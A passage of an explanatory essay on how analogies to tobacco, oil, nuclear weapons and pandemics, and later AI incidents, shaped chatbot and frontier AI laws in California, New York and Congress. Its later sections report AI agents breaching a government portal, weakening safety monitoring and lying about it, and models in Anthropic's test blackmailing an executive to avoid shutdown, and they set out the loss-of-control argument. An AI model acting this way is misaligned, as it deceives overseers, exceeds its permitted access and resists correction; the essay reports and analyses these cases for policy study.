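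Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the time for effective rules may be short. They acknowledge that AI differs from the early internet because developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release. A bigger gap is that they do not describe a security rule that officials could have imposed in 1988 or estimate its cost. The case shows that early choices can be hard to undo, but bad early rules can be hard to undo too.

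The tobacco case rests on better evidence. Several studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one from 1954 found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. The companies responded by paying for research and publicity that made the link look unproven. The first warning that American regulators required on packets, in 1966, was one cautious sentence. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

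AI companies, like tobacco companies, know more about their products than outsiders do. They resemble tobacco companies less in concealment, and Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Much of the researchers' evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous comes from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to publish. The researchers also have direct evidence of secrecy from a 2024 index of major developers, which gave average scores of 34 per cent for openness about training data, 31 per cent for openness about how developers reduce risks, and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society. Those scores are reason enough for disclosure rules, even without the tobacco comparison.

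The comparison with oil is meant instead to persuade officials to take forecasts seriously. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could rise by 25 per cent by 2000. Later modelling by researchers at ExxonMobil turned out to be between 63 and 83 per cent accurate. Yet in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risks, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

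A historian who chooses an industry whose forecasts came true will naturally conclude that people should have heeded those forecasts. Climate models also rest on well-understood physics, whereas Bommasani and colleagues report that experts on AI disagree about whether its largest dangers are decades or months away. The oil case is a good reason to make companies show their forecasts to independent reviewers, but reviewers cannot use it to decide which forecasts to believe.

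They contrast these failures with pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, where regulation left the industry healthy. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars in 1968. Here too they note a difference from AI, since a seat belt mostly protects its wearer, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. In all these comparisons, the older harm serves as a reason to act or a model for a type of rule. None of them measures how dangerous AI is, whereas X-ray injuries were used to measure the danger of radiation.

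### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

The evidence of harm from AI itself became much harder to ignore in 2024 and 2025. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service where people talk to invented characters as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died that April at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

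OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused her son's death. Suicide usually has more than one cause, and a lawsuit presents only the plaintiff's side. Still, the plaintiffs described harm from the product they wanted to control, and people could understand that harm without a comparison to another industry.

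Newsom signed California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had passed a narrower law that spring, which also required a procedure for suicidal users.

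As legislators drafted the Californian bill, its focus moved from the older harm, compulsive use, to the newer one, suicide. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and before Raine's death. An early version would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that critics of social media blame for compulsive use. Legislators removed that clause and kept the one about suicide. The three-hour reminder seems to be left over from the earlier worry about screen time.

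A rule written in response to direct harm may still fail to prevent it. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is accurate, ChatGPT was already doing much of what a basic suicide procedure would require, and the boy died anyway. The harder problem is how a chatbot behaves in the rest of a long conversation after it has given someone a helpline number.

The argument in Congress changed in a similar way. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senators who had led the 2023 hearing, proposed a ban on AI companions for minors in October 2025. By then bereaved parents, including Garcia and Raine's father, had testified to a Senate subcommittee. The social media comparison was by then more than two years old, and Congress had passed no general law on chatbots in that time. It did pass the Take It Down Act, which in May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent,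 including images made with AI.

The EU moved in the same direction in 2026, when it added bans on AI systems that produce such images or child sexual abuse material. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which give the legislators' reasons, refer to the widespread use of "nudification" apps and describe non-consensual images as sexual violence, particularly against women. Eguiluz and colleagues mention two well-known earlier cases, one involving minors in the Spanish town of Almendralejo and the other involving explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift.

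The 2026 ban covers systems intended to make the images. It also covers other systems if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The legislators' examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. AI developers were already using these methods, so this part of the Act draws much less on safety rules for toys and machines than the rest does.

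## Nuclear weapons, pandemics and industrial accidents as the harms behind frontier AI rules

Legislators who wrote rules for companion chatbots could name teenagers who had died, but supporters of rules against catastrophes from frontier AI have had no comparable victims to name. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 concern events that would kill or seriously injure dozens of people at once, and no one has traced such an event to a frontier model. Advocates have mostly cited nuclear weapons, epidemics and industrial disasters, and in 2026 they also began to cite what AI systems had done.

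### Nuclear war, pandemics and Chernobyl

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI.

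The signatories ranked the danger of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war without giving a reason, and they did not claim that AI would spread like a virus or explode like a bomb. The comparison is persuasive because governments already accept that the other two dangers deserve money and treaties. Pandemics have killed many millions of people, but the danger of nuclear war is partly a forecast, because nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

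A week earlier, Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI had written in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at most kinds of work. Altman and his co-founders wanted an authority that could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict how companies deploy the most powerful models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, so its founders had already seen the kind of harm they were trying to prevent.

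Chernobyl comes up mostly in predictions about future regulation. Some people who work on AI expect governments to do little until an "AI Chernobyl" frightens them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a 2025 interview that the head of a leading AI company had told him a disaster on that scale was the best case, because governments would not regulate without one. Russell did not name the person, so outsiders cannot check the story. The prediction treats a future disaster as a focusing event, and Chernobyl itself supports only part of it. Governments agreed on two treaties within months of the accident, but American officials had already been reviewing reactor designs for almost forty years.

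### What the nuclear comparison can support

Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. Some study the years when physicists first saw that a bomb was possible, and others deal with rivalry between states, international agencies, or safety rules within one country. Her *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports many objections to copying nuclear institutions directly:

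- A nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
- Inspectors can track uranium, but software spreads easily and changes fast.
- Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work.
- The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.
- Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and nothing has united them as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

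The last objection most weakens the claim that AI governance could follow the nuclear example before any disaster. The states that created the IAEA were reacting to direct harm from bombs. Anyone who wants a similar agency for AI has to persuade governments to create one without having experienced such harm.

Because software is hard to track, some of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling the specialised chips that AI developers need, much as inspectors control uranium. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments prepared the methods early. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. A thief could also copy the file containing a finished model and use it without the chips that produced it.

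Hatz replies to the critics that many of these comparisons never depended on close similarity. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary. For instance, one group adapted deterrence theory to describe a world in which rival states hold back from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's projects. It also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, seeing the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, and an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage would probably look just as unfair to its rivals. The history also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because serious officials once proposed that countries give up control of a decisive technology.

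Her defence is convincing for those three uses, though her method favours it. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the 43 works are mostly by people who had already found the comparison helpful. None of the three uses shows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how bad it would be. Writers on AI have taken ideas about treaties and agencies from nuclear history, but no measure of the danger like the one reactor reviewers took from X-ray injuries.

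Researchers who study domestic safety rules tend to look at nuclear power instead of weapons. Some recommend "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that a risk stays below a preset limit, as a reactor operator must. Others look to nuclear liability law, in which governments have capped what operators owe and backed their insurance. These proposals suit risks that experts know how to calculate. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that experts have no agreed method for evaluating whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or escape its developer's control. Without one, a developer can't show that the risk is below any limit.

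### Newsom's veto and the laws of 2025

California's legislature passed its first bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that had cost more than $100 million and taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to assess the risk of "critical harms", take precautions against them, and be able to shut a model down completely. The harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

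In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He rejected the bill because it selected models to regulate by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and because it did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. He said rules must be based on "empirical evidence and science", and noted that he had just signed more than a dozen bills about "specific, known risks". He did not compare AI with nuclear weapons or pandemics.

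The veto message accepts anticipatory rules in principle but asks for evidence that may be hard to get in advance. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, replied in a press release from the California State Senate that catastrophic threats might "materialize quickly", which made the veto a gamble. The disagreement is about how much warning people will get. If models become dangerous gradually, officials can wait for test results and still act in time, but if the first clear evidence is a disaster, Newsom's standard would allow a law only afterwards.

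Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the bill it replaced. No catastrophe had happened in between, but the new bill was milder and the evidence had changed. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto concluded that, in only a few months, evidence had grown that models could help novices with CBRN weapons and that people could lose control of models. A California State Senate press release on SB 53 quoted that finding. In its own findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wrote that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and named no past event.

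New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily revised version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. By October 2026, Illinois also had a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares how several of the bills define a catastrophe.

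| Law or bill | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Help with a CBRN weapon, attack critical infrastructure, or commit what would be a crime with little human oversight |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evade control |
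| RAISE Act, as first signed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Help with a CBRN weapon, or commit what would be a crime without human intervention |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (federal bill) | 50 or more | $1 billion or more | Nearly the same as SB 53, with cyber weapons added |

### Which parts of the definitions come from older harms

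The list of weapons clearly comes from outside AI. Armies and emergency services were planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks long before chatbots became a concern. Poison gas and atomic bombs had killed people on a large scale, and the anthrax letters of 2001 had shown that one person with laboratory skills could spread a disease on purpose.

For this part of the risk, older harms are also a fair measure of how bad an attack could be. A nerve agent would do the same damage whether its maker learned the recipe from a model or from a chemistry teacher. The same is true of an engineered influenza, so the comparison with pandemics has a real basis. AI would change how many people could make such weapons. Officials can't estimate that change from past attacks, so they have to test models. SB 53 reflects this distinction by excluding information that a person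 could easily find elsewhere.

The casualty figures don't come from any earlier disaster that the legislators cited. An earlier version of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used nearly the same number, and legislators there later halved it to match California. Neither state explained why it settled on more than 50 people. Officials also had no measurement behind the limit of 300 rems to the thyroid in the reactor siting rule. The figure of 10²⁶ calculations, which determines the models the laws cover, came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

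Much of the rest came from AI companies. According to SB 53's findings, the main developers had already voluntarily published plans for managing catastrophic risk, but not all of them reported consistently enough. The law made publishing these plans compulsory. American reactor officials similarly turned their reviewers' habits into a siting rule in 1962.

The agencies that handle the reports also came from other fields. Californian developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. New York at first assigned the reports to its attorney general and its homeland security and emergency division. The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gave the work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers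 and may charge developers for the cost.

New York's amendments also weakened the law. The first version barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The amended version drops the prohibition and caps those fines at $3 million. The prohibition might have been harder to remove if legislators had written these laws with a particular disaster in mind, as Congress did with some of the thalidomide clauses. That is a guess, but no victims or families were in a position to object.

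### Federal proposals in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with what Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls "unprecedented cyber capabilities". His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. The shift followed an announcement of what a model could do and came before any catastrophe.

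About two months later, members of the House of Representatives circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It largely kept the states' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but proposed a three-year override of state laws on developing models. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill's definition uses California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion and adds weapons for cyberattacks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In October Anthropic proposed a federal law with the same thresholds, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reported. Californian legislators had not explained their choice of thresholds, but within a year those figures had become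 the usual ones.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward two more proposals for frontier AI besides Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and none of the three had become law. The newsletter Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, as the FDA does for medicines. The SAFE AI Act, still an outline, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when models take unintended actions that harm other people. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

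The idea of putting evaluators inside companies may have come from nuclear power, where American regulators have kept resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. But banks have government examiners too, and a resemblance alone can't show which field the idea came from.

The sponsors gave different reasons for these proposals. Obernolte explained the FRONTIER Act by saying that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that Congress had to keep pace (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The day he introduced it, Baeza Garcia reported on a second House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). That bill followed a hack that an OpenAI model carried out by itself.

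Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) describes developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents". It calls these events "harbingers", then turns to the older comparison, Congress's failure to regulate social media. In November the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act relied much more on recent events. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs's complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer also cited "recent AI incidents" and expert warnings.

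By late 2026 the sponsors of new federal rules were citing harm and near misses from AI itself. These incidents changed their reasons more than the content of their bills. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe predates the July hack, and differs from the one in a 2025 California law mainly in its reference to cyber weapons. The SAFE AI Act's liability proposal is the most likely exception, since it concerns models that harm third parties, as a model does when it breaks into other companies' computers.

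### The incidents and who would have had to report them

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and use software as a person would. Most of the cases were from May or June, according to Fortune. In June one agent breached an Australian government portal that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government was planning tighter rules on AI, the Australian magazine Information Age reported in November.

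On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported OpenAI's view that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents had merely been too persistent in pursuing their tasks. The company added that it had no satisfying explanation.

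The Medicare breach caused a small direct harm, and anyone worried about catastrophes would also count it as a near miss. The 1952 accident at Canada's NRX reactor killed nobody, but American reactor specialists drew practical advice from it. Officials can learn from AI incidents in the same way only if they hear about them, and the state laws contain surprisingly little about such incidents.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days:

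- someone obtaining or altering a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, with death or injury as a result
- harm on the scale of a catastrophe
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm to have happened. On a plain reading, California's law would not have required a developer to report the Medicare breach unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The October cases come closer to being reportable, because one agent weakened monitoring and then lied about it, but OpenAI could argue that an agent being too persistent doesn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

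The first version of New York's law had a broader definition of a safety incident. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the behaviour gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Legislators replaced that definition with California's in March 2026, about two months before the cluster of cases that OpenAI later published. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, moved back towards the broader approach. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that three of the Act's four reporting triggers, including loss of control, require no actual harm.

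### Losing control of a capable system

The history of nuclear weapons, epidemics and factories has no precedent for a machine that works against the people in charge of it. Reactors run away because of physics, and viruses spread without any aim. The self-copying program that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988 spread out of control, but it did not search for ways around efforts to stop it.

The case for this risk therefore rests first on an argument. Developers train models to pursue goals, and training may not produce exactly the goals they intended. A system can reach many goals more easily if it keeps running and has more money, computing power or influence. A capable system with the wrong goals would then have a reason to resist correction, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed. MIRI, which wants the world to halt or strictly regulate the development of superintelligence, draws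 the most extreme conclusion, that such a system would disempower humanity and wipe it out. Any of these steps could be wrong. A system might have only short-term goals, for example, or be easy to monitor, and the final step depends on abilities that people can only estimate.

Experiments can partly test the argument. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in an invented company. In one scenario the model read in the company's email that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The result shows that a model can behave this way under pressure, but gives little evidence of how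 often it would in ordinary work.

SB 53 treats such findings separately. Its clause on deceptive models applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That is sensible, because a company should not have to file an emergency report every time a deliberately provocative test succeeds. The legal category therefore begins with near misses in real use, and the October 2026 cases look like early examples. They make it much harder to dismiss one step of the argument, that agents will sometimes interfere with oversight. They are weaker evidence of why the agents did it. Better training may correct an agent that switches off a monitor because the monitor is in its way, but an agent that does so to escape control would be more likely to hide its next attempt.

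The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, addresses this danger directly. It would have the Department of Energy test whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or "exceed human oversight or operational control", according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. The department would also draft options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the senators for taking superintelligence seriously. The Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, and the government's 1946 nuclear monopoly is the obvious American precedent for taking over a whole technology. Although the bill would use an institution from the nuclear field, the concern about superintelligence rests entirely on argument and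 tests.

In 1947, Teller's committee of reactor reviewers also had to imagine an accident that nobody had seen. They could calculate how fast a reactor's power would rise and how much radioactive material it held, whereas nobody has an equation for how a capable AI system would behave if it stopped following instructions. But AI researchers can run thousands of trials on a real model at little cost, which the committee could never have done with a melting core.

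### Critics of the catastrophic comparisons

Some critics object to discussing AI through visions of disaster. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three texts: MIRI's account of extinction risk, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms such as bias and surveillance. They argue that predictions of extinction lead people to favour expert control and that Andreessen's optimism leads them to reject regulation. They also think some scholars of present harms come close to seeing reform as useless. Oldenburg and Papyshev want policy makers to avoid "speculative dogmatism" of any kind and to prefer practical measures.

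Oldenburg and Papyshev's warning applies best to people who treat a forecast as settled. An AI expert who expects extinction and one who expects abundance may both neglect new evidence. But one text from each camp isn't enough to show that these stories have narrowed what governments do. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents, which is close to the practical measures they recommend.

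Andreessen objects on different grounds, treating warnings about technology as old myths like Frankenstein and regulation as a threat to growth that would benefit everyone. This is a fair challenge to a bill supported only by analogies, but it is weaker against one supported by tests and by cases of AI agents breaking into other people's systems, because those events actually happened. Whether they foreshadow anything worse is still disputable.

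Critics who study present harms are right that a threshold of 50 casualties in a single incident excludes many harms. It would not have covered the Dutch families whom officials wrongly accused of fraud, or the death of Sewell Setzer, and it would miss a hundred similar deaths if they followed separate conversations. But comparisons with catastrophes did not lead California's legislators to neglect such cases. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and the law on companion chatbots two weeks later.
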